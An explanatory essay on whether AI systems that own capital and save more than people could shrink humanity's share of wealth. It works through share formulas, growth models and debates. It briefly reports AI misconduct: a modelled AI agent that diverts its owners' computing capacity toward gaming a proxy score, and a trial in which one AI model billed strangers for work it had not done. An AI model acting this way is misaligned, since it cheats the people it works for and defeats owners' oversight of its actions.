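# AI systems owning capital and outsaving their human counterparts

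## What would it mean for an AI to own capital and save?

Nearly everything that earns an income today, from farmland to shares in chip makers, belongs to people, either directly or through companies, funds and governments. Several economists and writers on AI have asked whether that would last if AI systems could also own property. They worry that people's share of wealth could shrink even without theft or force, because an owner who reinvests almost all of an income gets richer faster than one who spends most of it, and an AI system might have very little to spend money on. This could happen even while people kept getting richer. If people and AIs start with $100 each, and the human holding doubles while the AI holding grows tenfold, the human share drops from a half to a sixth. Such a drop is called dilution, a term from company finance, where a shareholder's percentage falls when the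 firm issues new shares to somebody else.

### Capital, returns and saving

Capital is anything a person or organization owns that produces income, such as machines, computing hardware, buildings, land or shares in firms. The return on capital, usually written r, is its yearly income after depreciation, as a fraction of its value. Depreciation is the value it loses to wear and obsolescence. Computing hardware depreciates quickly. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel that set off much of the current debate, cites an estimate of 30% a year for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10%. An owner's saving rate, s, is the fraction of income the owner reinvests instead of spending, and outsaving means reinvesting a larger fraction than other owners do.

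A household might own $200,000 in shares and earn $60,000 a year in wages. At a 5% return, the shares bring in $10,000, so its income is $70,000. If it spends $63,000 and reinvests the other $7,000, its saving rate is 10% and it ends the year with $207,000 in shares.

One seventh of this household's income comes from capital. The share of a whole country's income that comes from capital is called the capital share, and the rest, paid to workers as wages, is the labour share. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40%. They use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Some people might still work, even for high pay, but production would not depend on them and nearly all income would come from capital.

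If the household loses its wages, its income is $10,000, and saving 10% of that adds only $1,000 a year to its shares. To add $7,000 a year as before, it would have to save 70% of its income and live on $3,000. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy, which would help this household a good deal, but would help every other owner too.

### Why wages matter to the question

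As long as production needs workers, heavy saving by one group tends to benefit everyone who works. Each extra unit of capital adds less when there are only so many workers to use it; in Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, returns therefore fall and wages rise, which partly offsets the savers' advantage. AIs that saved heavily and built factories would raise human pay, provided the factories still needed human workers.

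Full automation removes that correction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model in which output requires physical capital and cognitive work, which can come from people or AI. While AI only assists people, human cognitive work remains the bottleneck and earns a large share of income. Once AI can perform all the essential cognitive tasks, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and physical capital's share of income approaches 100%.

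When nearly all income goes to capital, people's income depends mostly on how much capital they own. Suppose AI systems owned half of all capital. With a capital share of 40%, people would still receive 80% of all income, because they would get all wages and half of capital income. With a capital share of 95%, they would receive 52.5%, and any further fall in their share of capital would reduce their income almost proportionally. That income would also be very unevenly distributed, since about a quarter of Americans, by Trammell and Patel's figures, have no wealth or owe more than they own.

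Economists disagree about whether wages will shrink that far. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and find that wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, suggested in a June 2026 conversation with Patel that people may keep paying extra for a human doctor or tutor because a human is doing the work, and that this demand could keep labour's share of income from falling. If either possibility holds, people could own a shrinking share of the world's capital and still earn a good living, and AI ownership would matter much less for their incomes.

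### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

The claim that "AI will end up owning everything" can describe at least three arrangements. An AI system may manage a person's money. It may run a company, trust or foundation whose profits belong to people (an AI-run entity). Or it may be an AI owner, which holds property in its own right, with no person entitled to any of it.

These cases are easy to confuse because the same software could do the same work in all of them. Korinek (2026) describes a ladder of machine agency in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*. At the bottom, a calculator computes while a person decides. Next, an adviser makes recommendations that a person approves. Above that, a delegated agent pursues objectives that a person has set, and at the top, an autonomous actor interprets or sets objectives itself. The levels differ in who decides, so a company could move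 through all of them without any change in who owns its shares.

A made-up company with a single data centre shows the difference. Its land, buildings and power equipment are worth $400 million and its chips $600 million. It owes $200 million to human lenders, which leaves $800 million of owners' equity. In a year it receives $400 million from customers, spends $110 million on electricity and other running costs, writes off $200 million in depreciation (nearly all of it on the chips) and pays $10 million in interest. Its profit before tax is $80 million, a 10% return on equity.

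| | AI manages a person's money | AI-run entity | AI owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the equity | One person | Human shareholders | An AI system |
| Who decides what to do with the profit | The person, on AI advice | The AI management | The AI system |
| Who may spend the profit | The person | The shareholders, once the management pays it out | No person |
| Human claims after a year of full reinvestment, loans included | $1,080 million | $1,080 million on paper | $200 million |

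When the AI only manages money, its thrift benefits its client. If it persuades her to reinvest the whole profit, her equity rises to $880 million. She becomes richer relative to other people, and humanity as a whole loses nothing.

In the AI-run entity, the accounts look the same. The shareholders are the beneficial owners, meaning the people ultimately entitled to the income or value of the assets. The reinvested $80 million is theirs too, and on paper their stakes have not been diluted. In practice, what they hold depends on whether they can get money out by compelling a dividend, dismissing the management or selling to a buyer who expects to be able to do one of those things. The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that they could, because investors already have little control over managers who know the business far better than they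 do, and would have even less over managers who are faster and cleverer than any investor. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, makes a similar point about corporations in general, which accumulate wealth while their human stakeholders have only "limited control rights".

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) formally models a version of this. Human-owned firms give computing capacity to an AI agent that values both the firm's profit and a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent diverts capacity to the score until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds in score. The owners know this and keep full title, but they cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. Market prices restrain the agent somewhat, because diversion lowers wages and so makes the remaining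 useful work more profitable. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence about real agents, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The model also assumes that diverted capacity is used up, whereas dilution would require the agent to keep and reinvest it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI-run corporations, suggests that the human owner of a well-performing AI-run corporation might rationally pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If the AI saved that salary, it would move closer to owning capital itself.

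AI-run businesses do not always have a surplus to divert. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the models earned no revenue and ran up about $2,800 in computing costs, and one of them billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The trial does not show what a longer or better-funded one would produce.

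That question about control does not arise with an AI owner, because no human is entitled to the wealth. Today AI systems are themselves property, as Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out, and whatever they earn belongs to the companies that own them. For an AI to own a company's assets instead of being one of them, the law would have to change or someone would have to find a way around it. Every dollar the AI reinvested would then add to wealth that no person could claim. People would still have a stake through the lenders' $200 million, but it would be fixed and would not grow with the company. Growiec and colleagues treat this case the same way as foreign ownership. If capital earns rK and outsiders own a fraction ζ of it, the domestic population receives (1 − ζ)rK, whether the outsiders are foreigners or machines.

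### The claim and where it came from

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), presented at a meeting of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, was an early statement of the idea that machines might accumulate resources within ordinary property law, and listed "superior productivity, greater patience" among the reasons. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business at Korinek's university, presented the argument to business readers and cited the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. In 2024, Beren compared humanity to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital of its day but lost its lead to the owners of new kinds of capital.

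In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lawyers Salib and Goldstein proposed, as a safety measure, that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as corporations can, so that they would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own all the property.

In their December 2025 essay on inequality among people, Trammell and Patel argued that after full automation those who save the most will pull ever further ahead. The blogger Zvi replied the same week, in *Dos Capital*, that they had tacitly assumed people would remain the main holders of capital, and that if AIs may own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi defended such rights as a protection for people, who would live as "pure rentiers" on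 what they own. He expanded on this in a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell argued that anyone whose appetite for capital never runs out will save more and in the long run hold most of the wealth. Imas thought such appetites were rare in people but had no strong view about AIs. In September, Growiec and colleagues described a "dual" economy in which people and AIs both accumulate capital and the human share gradually vanishes. They deliberately leave preferences unspecified, so they do not derive this outcome from how much either side saves.

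The version that does rest on saving is easiest to see against a world where nothing shifts. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises one: everybody gets equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was. Equal returns are not quite enough for that. Trammell and Patel's list of conditions also includes equal tax rates, no shocks to wealth and equal saving rates. Put AIs in the place of the high savers and the claim becomes a chain:

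1. AI systems can own property, or control it so completely that no person can draw on it.
2. They save a larger fraction of their income than people do.
3. They earn at least the same return.
4. Nothing resets the process, whether a tax, a confiscation, a ruinous loss or a spending spree.
5. So the human share of wealth falls towards zero.

The chain leaves open how AIs get their first capital. It could come from a salary of the kind *How to Count AIs* describes, or from a gift. Beren argues that it could come from value existing owners fail to capture. If they miss even 1% of the value created in each round of growth, newcomers collect and compound it, and the old owners' share shrinks geometrically. This would make the premise about saving unnecessary, but only if the uncaptured value goes almost entirely to AIs. People can also start companies and make lucky investments, but Beren expects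 AIs to collect nearly all of this value because they will be the ones who understand the new economy.

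## How quickly would a high-saving owner's share grow?

Suppose AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and people own the rest. If both earn the same return, the time AIs take to reach half depends on how much each side reinvests. The calculation below holds saving rates fixed and leaves out risk and taxes.

### The share formula

Call AI wealth A and human wealth H. AI wealth earns r_A·A a year, and the AIs reinvest a fraction s_A of that, so A grows at the rate s_A·r_A. Human wealth grows at s_H·r_H for the same reason. If nobody earns wages and these rates stay constant, then after t years

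A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^((s_A·r_A − s_H·r_H)t)

where A₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts and e is about 2.718. AIs own half of everything when A/H reaches 1.

If AIs save 99% of their income and people save 70%, far more than they do now, the exponent at an equal return r is 0.29rt. The ratio starts at 1/99, so it has to grow 99-fold to reach 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6/(0.29r), or roughly 15.8/r years. That is 317 years at a 5% return, 53 years at 30% and 16 years at 100%. The higher returns are guesses about a fully automated economy. Patel spoke of earning 30% by investing in data centres, and Trammell and Patel use 100% to illustrate how fast investors could move their capital abroad. The formula also assumes continuous reinvestment; if owners reinvested once a year, it would take 330, 66 and 29 years.

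The change would be hard to notice for a long time. At a 5% return, the AI share rises by about 0.014 percentage points in the first year and takes 165 years to reach 10%. It takes another 152 years to reach 50%, by which point it is rising by 0.36 points a year.

At 5%, AI wealth grows 1.45 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. Similar gaps already exist among people. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest 0.001% held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold over 6% today. By the same formula, this implies that their wealth grew about 1.4 points a year faster than everyone else's. Some of that difference comes from new fortunes, since the people in the top group change.

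### A falling share is different from falling wealth

Human wealth grows at 0.7r throughout the example. At a 5% return, it doubles about every 20 years. By the time AIs own half of all wealth, human wealth has grown about 66,000-fold and AI wealth 6.5 million-fold. Both multiples are the same at any return, because a higher r speeds up growth and shortens the time until AIs own half in equal proportion. At that point people still spend about 30 times as much as the AIs, because they spend 30% of their income and the AIs spend 1%.

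The formula allows people's share of total wealth to shrink, but not the amount they own, which would fall only if they spent more than they earned or lost some of their property. Similarly, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that pay could rise even as labour's share of income went to zero, because people would keep some comparative advantage and could gain by trading with machines.

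Zvi would happily live in a world where others owned galaxies if his own wealth grew a thousandfold and there was no ageing or death. He is more concerned that enough wealth becomes power, which depends on an owner's share of total wealth.

Shares also matter for anything in limited supply. Trammell gave Patel the example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. Counted in robots, the interest rate is about 10,000%, but the price of robots is collapsing and the number of ballerinas hasn't grown. A 66,000-fold gain measured in machines might therefore buy only a little more of what machines cannot make. If AIs and people wanted the same land, people's ability to buy it would depend on their wealth relative to the AIs', however fast both were growing.

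### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes part of the example and gives the number of years until AIs own half of all wealth. The column headings show the returns that people earn.

| Case | 5% return | 30% return | 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs start with 1% and save 99%; people save 70% | 317 | 53 | 16 |
| AIs start with 0.01% | 635 | 106 | 32 |
| People save 90% | 1,021 | 170 | 51 |
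| People save 20% | 116 | 19 | 6 |
| Both save 70%, but AIs earn returns a fifth higher | 656 | 109 | 33 |
| AIs start with nothing but earn wages | 190 | 32 | 9 |

The starting share matters surprisingly little. Cutting it a hundredfold only doubles the wait.

A difference in returns can have the same effect as a difference in saving. If both sides saved 70%, AIs would need returns 41% higher than people's, such as 7.1% against 5%, to match the original example. If people's returns were 41% higher than the AIs', people would keep their share despite saving less. An owner who already saves 99% has almost no room to save more, but returns have no such ceiling. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households persistently earn better returns than others, and finds that the spread of returns affected the distribution of wealth more than efforts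 to avoid wealth taxes did. That comparison doesn't show whether returns also matter more than saving.

The last row assumes that people spend a fifteenth of their consumption budget on hiring AIs, which at a 5% return is 0.1% of human wealth a year. The AIs save 99% of these wages and of the returns on their savings. They overtake people sooner than AIs that began with 1% and had no wages. Even if they saved only 70%, like people, their wealth would still catch up, but only after about 1,400 years at a 5% return, because the ratio would rise linearly instead of exponentially.

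An AI can save wages only if it is paid. Assadi's proposal, as he described it to AXRP, includes a right for AIs to earn wages and to refuse work. But competition might still push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because AIs are easy to copy, leaving them nothing to save.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study this kind of income across the whole economy. They call AI workers "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but can be expanded through investment, like other capital. Early on, human workers' savings fund some of the further automation, which may be removing their jobs. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour can fund continued automation without workers' savings. A further advance in automation can help sustain breakaway even if it lowers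 total output, provided it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines. The owners in this model need not be AIs, but if they were, people could no longer slow the process by saving less.

Wossnig's simulation also includes a foreign company that collects AI licence fees worth about an eighth of a country's output. The foreign-owned share of that country's capital gradually rises to about 70%. When the fees grow with automation to a quarter of output or more, foreigners end up owning almost all of the capital. An AI owner collecting the same fees would have the same effect on domestic ownership.

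The return affects timing most. Raising it from 5% to 100% shortens every wait twentyfold, while lowering people's saving rate from 90% to 20% shortens it about ninefold. Automation may itself raise returns. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that it increases inequality partly by raising returns to wealth, and that the same process makes stagnant wages more likely. The saving gap matters more for whether AIs overtake people at all. If both earn the same return and neither earns wages, even a small lasting gap is enough.

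### Why accumulation used to correct itself

In the example, the world's total wealth grows about 130,000-fold before AIs own half of it, and the return never falls. Economists call an economy like this an AK economy, meaning that output is proportional to capital. (The A in that name stands for productivity and has nothing to do with AI wealth.)

No economy has worked that way so far, because production has required workers as well as capital. How much capital depends on workers is determined by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative price changes. If this elasticity is 0.5 and capital starts with 30% of income, doubling the capital stock with the same number of workers raises output by 18% and wages by 38%, but cuts the return on each unit of capital by 65% before depreciation. Capital owners as a group then earn 31%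 less than they did before the extra saving.

This is why Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to argue that accumulation by the rich had always tended to widen inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been easy to substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also note that capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for centuries, as one would expect if capital and labour were complements.

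Wages also give people something to save. Suppose people receive all the wages and save 70% of their total income, while AIs live only off capital and save 99% of their income. The AIs' share of wealth then grows only if capital's share of income is above about 71%. At a capital share of 95%, the human share of wealth falls to about 13% and stays there. If people saved only 20%, they would end up with 38% of wealth even at a capital share of 40%, which is roughly the top of the historical range. As capital's share approaches 100%, the share of wealth that people keep in the long run falls towards zero. *Wealth Distribution, Elasticity of Substitution and Piketty* (Zamparelli, 2017) proves a similar result for two classes of people. If capitalists save more than workers, and capital can replace labour easily enough for accumulation alone to sustain growth, the capitalists' share of wealth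 approaches 100%.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital will ever outgrow labour without limit. For that to happen, capital's return before depreciation must always exceed depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year that he thinks savers want for waiting. Scarce land or energy could eventually pull the return below that level. The fast progress in AI that lets machines replace workers also raises depreciation, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might rise to 60 or 70% and stop.

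The objection is serious for the share formula. If the return began at 30% and fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the AI share in the original example would rise from 1% to about 5% and never go higher. Trammell and Patel accept that natural resources, which now earn about 5% of world income, would presumably earn nearly all of it once solar panels and robot factories filled the world. They think this could be far in the future. AIs would need only 16 years at a 100% return.

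### Trammell and Patel's inequality spiral

Even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel expect full automation to leave income extremely unequal. They suggest a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising from 0.95, because the rich have tended to save more than the poor and to earn higher returns.

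They do not try to explain why the rich save more, because any lasting difference in saving would be enough for their argument. They argue that returns are unequal because access to investments is unequal. Large American university endowments earned more than small ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Private companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. New entrepreneurs have often displaced old fortunes, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were machines that existing owners could buy and bequeath. The argument about returns is less secure than the one about saving. Trammell himself told Patel in June that he expected ordinary people's access to investments to keep improving in the long run, partly because AI could make it easier for companies to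 go public.

### When the high saver is an AI

In Trammell and Patel's essay, the high savers whose share of wealth grows are rich people and their heirs. If the high savers are instead AI systems that own capital, their growing share reduces the share held by humanity as a whole, and redistributing wealth more equally among humans would not restore any of it.

Fewer things would also interrupt an AI's saving. Trammell argues that misers do not already own most wealth because "dissipation shocks" broke up their fortunes when they left the money to children who squandered it or foundations that spent it. An AI that kept running and kept its goals would not need an heir. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to look for better ways to restrict what their heirs do with the money, and they note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy.

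If large investors earn higher rates of return, an AI with a small stake would start with a lower rate than a human billionaire. Zvi instead expects AIs to earn the best returns, because they would be the best investors.

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described what he called a naive model, in which the share of wealth held by those who do not invest gradually falls until very patient owners hold nearly everything. He thought the model did not fit the past because the most valuable resource was people, and those who control resources today cannot control the next generation. Machines are different because whoever builds them can own them. Christiano thought this could lock in the distribution of wealth for a very long time, perhaps after much of it had passed to machines with alien values. He considered that outcome plausible but "very far from certain".

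## Does economic theory say the most patient owner ends up with everything?

The share formula takes saving rates as given. Economists usually derive them from an owner's patience, which they measure by a discount rate, ρ. This is how fast the owner's concern for future spending falls with delay. An owner with a discount rate of 5% cares half as much about enjoyment 14 years away as about the same enjoyment now. At a rate of 1%, concern takes 69 years to halve.

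In the best-known model of owners who differ in patience, the owner with the lowest discount rate ends up with all the capital, however small the difference. But everyone else in that model still earns a wage, and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, though full automation might change both.

### From Ramsey's conjecture to a proof

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyment relative to earlier enjoyment, and without discounting his rule called for a great deal of saving. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. He then allowed for discounting, and at the end of the paper he conjectured that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and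 the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the highest rate of enjoyment that a community could ever reach by accumulating capital.

Ramsey's argument covered only economies in which wealth and spending had stopped changing. The economist Robert Becker proved this case in 1980, assuming that households cannot borrow. In his model the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others spend exactly what they earn in wages. Truman Bewley's 1982 model allows borrowing. Impatient households in it borrow against their future wages to spend more early on, and after a finite time they consume nothing because everything they earn goes to their creditors.

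Becker had shown where such an economy could settle, but not that it would settle there from every starting point. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that it does. In the model, a fixed number of households live forever, foresee all future prices and are too small to influence them. Every household works, and none can borrow. Firms use capital and labour, and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. One household has a lower discount rate than all the others.

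A household in this model keeps its wealth constant only if the return, after depreciation, equals its discount rate. If the return is higher, waiting pays more than the household demands for it, so the household accumulates. If the return is lower, it spends its wealth down. A single return cannot equal several different discount rates, and if the return stayed above the lowest of them, the most patient household would go on accumulating and push it down. The economy therefore comes to rest where

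r = ρ₁

with ρ₁ standing for the lowest discount rate. At that return everybody else would like to spend more than they earn. They have no wealth left to spend and cannot borrow, so they live on their wages.

To show that this happens within a finite time, Mitra and Sorger first show that an impatient household cannot keep its wealth above zero forever. If it did, its spending would eventually fall towards zero, because the return cannot stay far enough above ρ₁ for long enough to reward so much waiting. But the household can always spend its wage, so it would not choose a plan that left it spending almost nothing. Every impatient household must therefore run out of wealth again and again.

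The next part of the proof shows that wages and the return on capital settle down, because the total capital stock cannot peak above its steady-state level and so cannot cycle around it forever. Once wages and the return have nearly settled, an impatient household that has run out of wealth never starts saving again. To start, it would have to spend less than its wage. From then on its spending would fall while its wage hardly changed, so it would keep adding to its savings and never run out, which contradicts the first part of the proof. The most patient household therefore owns everything after some date, which the proof does not determine.

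The most patient household may not end up with everything if households make decisions once per period, as in Becker's version. Total capital can then jump from above its steady-state level to below it, and wages and returns can fluctuate forever. An impatient household may therefore save in a good period to get through a bad one. Mitra and Sorger cite an example by Michael Stern in which the wealth of impatient households never converges to zero, and another, by Becker and co-authors, in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of wealth.

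Economists have mostly excluded such cases with extra assumptions. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* lists several, including that capital owners' total income rises whenever the capital stock does. This assumption can fail when machines depend heavily on workers, as in the earlier example where doubling the capital stock cut capital owners' income by 31%. It could hardly fail after full automation, when nearly all income goes to capital, so the counterexamples give little reason to doubt that a more patient AI owner would end up with everything.

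### What full automation changes

While workers are still needed, losing all the capital to a more patient owner need not make people poorer. Suppose capital always receives a third of output and depreciates by 5% a year, and people with a discount rate of 5% own all of it. An AI with a discount rate of 1% then eventually comes to own all the capital. Its saving pushes the return down from 5% to 1%. At that point, the capital stock is 2.15 times as large and wages are 29% higher. People now earn about 3% more from wages alone than they did before from wages and capital together.

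Full automation could remove this compensation, because wages may vanish. A government could replace them with a guaranteed income, but Bewley's result suggests that if people could borrow against all their future payments, the impatient would again end up with nothing to live on.

In an AK economy, the return on capital doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so patient owners would not push it down to their own discount rate. According to Hayashi (2020), *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, an owner's wealth at a constant return grows without limit if the owner's discount rate is below that return, and shrinks towards zero (or a subsistence level) if it is above. Two owners with different discount rates can therefore both get richer forever, while the less patient one's share of total wealth goes to zero.

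The simplest case to calculate is logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of spending adds the same amount to an owner's satisfaction. With a constant return, Ramsey's rule then makes spending grow at r − ρ a year. If the owner has no wages, the present value of its future spending, discounted at r, must equal its wealth. The owner therefore spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year, whatever the return. Its wealth grows at r − ρ, and its saving rate is 1 − ρ/r.

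At a 10% return, an owner with a discount rate of 1% saves 90% of its income, and its wealth grows by 9% a year. An owner with a discount rate of 5% saves 50%, and its wealth grows by 5% a year. If each starts with $1 million, the patient owner has $8.1 billion after 100 years of continuous compounding and the impatient one has $148 million. The impatient owner's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 1.8%, even though it becomes about 148 times richer.

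In exchange, the impatient owner gets to spend more early on. It spends $50,000 in the first year, compared with the patient owner's $10,000, and continues to spend more for 40 years. Hayashi points out that if two such households start with the same wealth and earnings, neither would prefer the other's lifetime plan. He finds the outcome harder to defend when each "household" is a family over several generations, because people don't choose whether their ancestors were impatient.

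The impatient owner's share falls at the same rate whatever the return. At a 100% return, the two owners would save 99% and 95% of their income, and their growth rates would still be four percentage points apart. If AIs had a discount rate of 1% and people had one of 5%, AIs that began with 1% of the world's wealth would need about 115 years to reach half, at any return. With fixed saving rates, raising the return from 5% to 100% cut the wait from 317 years to 16. The very short timelines in the earlier table therefore depend on people not saving a larger fraction of their income when returns become enormous.

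### Patience is not the only preference that matters

Logarithmic utility belongs to a larger family, in which the wealth of an owner without wages grows at

(r − ρ)/θ

a year. Here θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to the owner. When spending doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if θ is 1, and by three quarters if θ is 2. An owner with a high θ gains little from being much richer later, and so spends more now. The table shows four owners who each start with $1 million and earn 10%.

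| Discount rate (ρ) | θ | Income saved | Growth per year | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 9% | $8.1 billion |
| 5% | 1 | 50% | 5% | $148 million |
| 1% | 2 | 45% | 4.5% | $90 million |
| 5% | 2 | 25% | 2.5% | $12 million |

The owner in the third row is much more patient than the one in the second, but saves less and falls behind. Even an owner that did not discount the future at all would save only half its income if its θ were 2, and at a 10% return it would only tie with the owner in the second row. In an AK economy, then, the owner with the highest value of (r − ρ)/θ ends up with everything, and that is not always the most patient one. In Becker's model, θ does not affect who ends up with everything, because nobody's spending grows once the economy has settled down.

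When θ differs between AIs and people, the gap between their growth rates also depends on the return. If both had the same discount rate but people had the higher θ, the gap would widen as the return rose.

An owner with a low enough θ would reinvest everything, because postponing spending would always be worthwhile, however long it had already waited. At a 10% return and a discount rate of 1%, this happens at any θ of 0.9 or less. An AI that valued its thousandth data centre almost as much as its first would have a θ close to zero. AIs may not have such preferences, but those that did would not need to be unusually patient to save almost everything.

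If the return eventually fell, as Albrecht expects when land or energy becomes scarce, impatient owners would do worse in absolute terms. In the earlier example of two owners with logarithmic utility, if the return settled at the patient owner's discount rate of 1%, the impatient owner would still spend 5% of its wealth a year. Its wealth would therefore shrink by 4% a year, leaving about 1.8% after a century. Its share of the total would fall as fast as it did at a 10% return, but its wealth and spending would fall too. Its wealth would never run out, because an owner with no other income always keeps something to live on. The households in Mitra and Sorger's model can run out of wealth because they have wages.

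People also differ in patience, and the human share of wealth in the long run depends mostly on the most patient of them. Suppose AIs own half of all wealth, and 1% of human wealth belongs to people with the same discount rate and θ as the AIs. If everyone else is less patient, the human share levels off at about 1% of the total, with nearly all of it owned by those patient people.

### Which exceptions would survive AI ownership?

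Garleanu and Panageas observe that models in which owners live forever and have different preferences generally end with one type of owner dominating, because preferences affect how fast each owner's wealth grows. This has not happened in real societies, and economists have proposed many reasons why. Several of these reasons depend on wages or on a falling return on capital, so they would no longer apply in a fully automated economy.

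Population growth is one such reason. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models it as the arrival of new owners who live forever and start with no wealth. The paper assumes capital and labour are substitutes in production. The economy then settles into either Ramsey's division, where only the most patient own capital, or a state where less patient people own some too. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can each move it from the first state to the second.

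Surprisingly, taxing workers or subsidising capital can spread ownership, as can government debt. A likely explanation is that all three policies tend to raise the return savers receive. Newcomers keep spreading the capital stock over more people, so the return has to stay above the lowest discount rate for accumulation to keep up. If it also exceeds the second-lowest discount rate, the next most patient group will find it worthwhile to save too. Government debt absorbs savings that would otherwise have gone into capital, a labour tax leaves workers less to save, and a capital subsidy goes directly to owners.

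This exception would probably not survive full automation on its own. Newcomers in the model can save from their wages, but without wages a person born with no inheritance would have nothing to save. If parents shared their wealth with their children, a higher birth rate would only divide the same human wealth among more people. Giving every newborn a stake in productive assets, a form of universal basic capital, could replace the missing wages if AI owners helped pay for it.

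Impatient people also keep some wealth if they enjoy owning it or the status it brings. *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen, 2012) adds this taste for wealth to Becker's model, and impatient households then keep some wealth even when the return is below their discount rate. With realistic numbers, the model produces a large group with little wealth and a tiny, extremely rich group, much as in the United States. A stronger taste for wealth reduces inequality in the model.

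Wages are again the equalising force. In Suen's model, a household with a good wage and small savings spends a lot relative to its wealth, which makes saving another dollar especially attractive. If nobody had wages, two owners whose wealth grew at the same rate would have to spend the same fraction of it. Both would then get the same extra benefit from saving, so the less patient one would still fall behind. A stronger taste for wealth would work like a lower discount rate and favour whichever owner had it, whether a person or an AI.

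Suen also mentions work by Sorger on owners who are large enough to affect the return. Such an owner has a reason to invest less, because investing more lowers the return on everything it already owns. The resulting higher return can make it worthwhile for less patient savers to hold capital too. In an AK economy more investment would not lower the return, so even a very large AI owner would not have this reason to invest less.

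### If AIs grew impatient as they grew rich

Other exceptions depend on the owners' traits, and could survive automation if AIs shared those traits. Epstein and Hynes (1983), in *The Rate of Time Preference and Dynamic Economic Analysis*, and Lucas and Stokey (1984) modelled people whose discount rates can rise as they consume more or grow richer. Everyone then accumulates wealth until their discount rate rises to match the return. Naturally patient people reach that point at a higher level of wealth, but the others keep some too. If everybody had the same preferences, they would all end up equally rich.

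Economists find the assumption convenient because it makes their models stable, but there is little other reason to adopt it. *On decreasing impatience* calls it one of the most controversial assumptions in the field and says the evidence does not justify it. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, likewise see no tendency for wealthy people to accumulate less as they get richer.

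Wealth may instead make people more patient. Strulik (2012) assumes this in *Patience and prosperity*, so people in the model save more as they get richer and become wealthier still. The resulting pattern fits the history of European saving and growth since the High Middle Ages. In Hayashi's model, households can invest in becoming more patient, for instance through education. Those that start with enough wealth and patience invest in more of both, while the rest stop investing in patience and gradually lose their wealth. This produces Ramsey's two classes even though nobody's discount rate is fixed.

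People would keep their share in this way only if the AIs became less patient as they grew richer. An AI whose discount rate rose with its wealth until it matched the return would stop accumulating. If people's discount rates rose like this but the AIs' did not, people would stop accumulating while the AIs continued, and people's share would fall faster than if their discount rate had stayed the same.

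*Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) reports that when people differ both in their discount rates and in how strongly immediate spending tempts them, several kinds of owner can keep wealth in the long run. The most patient may even consume less than others who are less easily tempted. This helps impatient people only if the patient owner is the one who struggles with temptation, and an AI might not be tempted at all.

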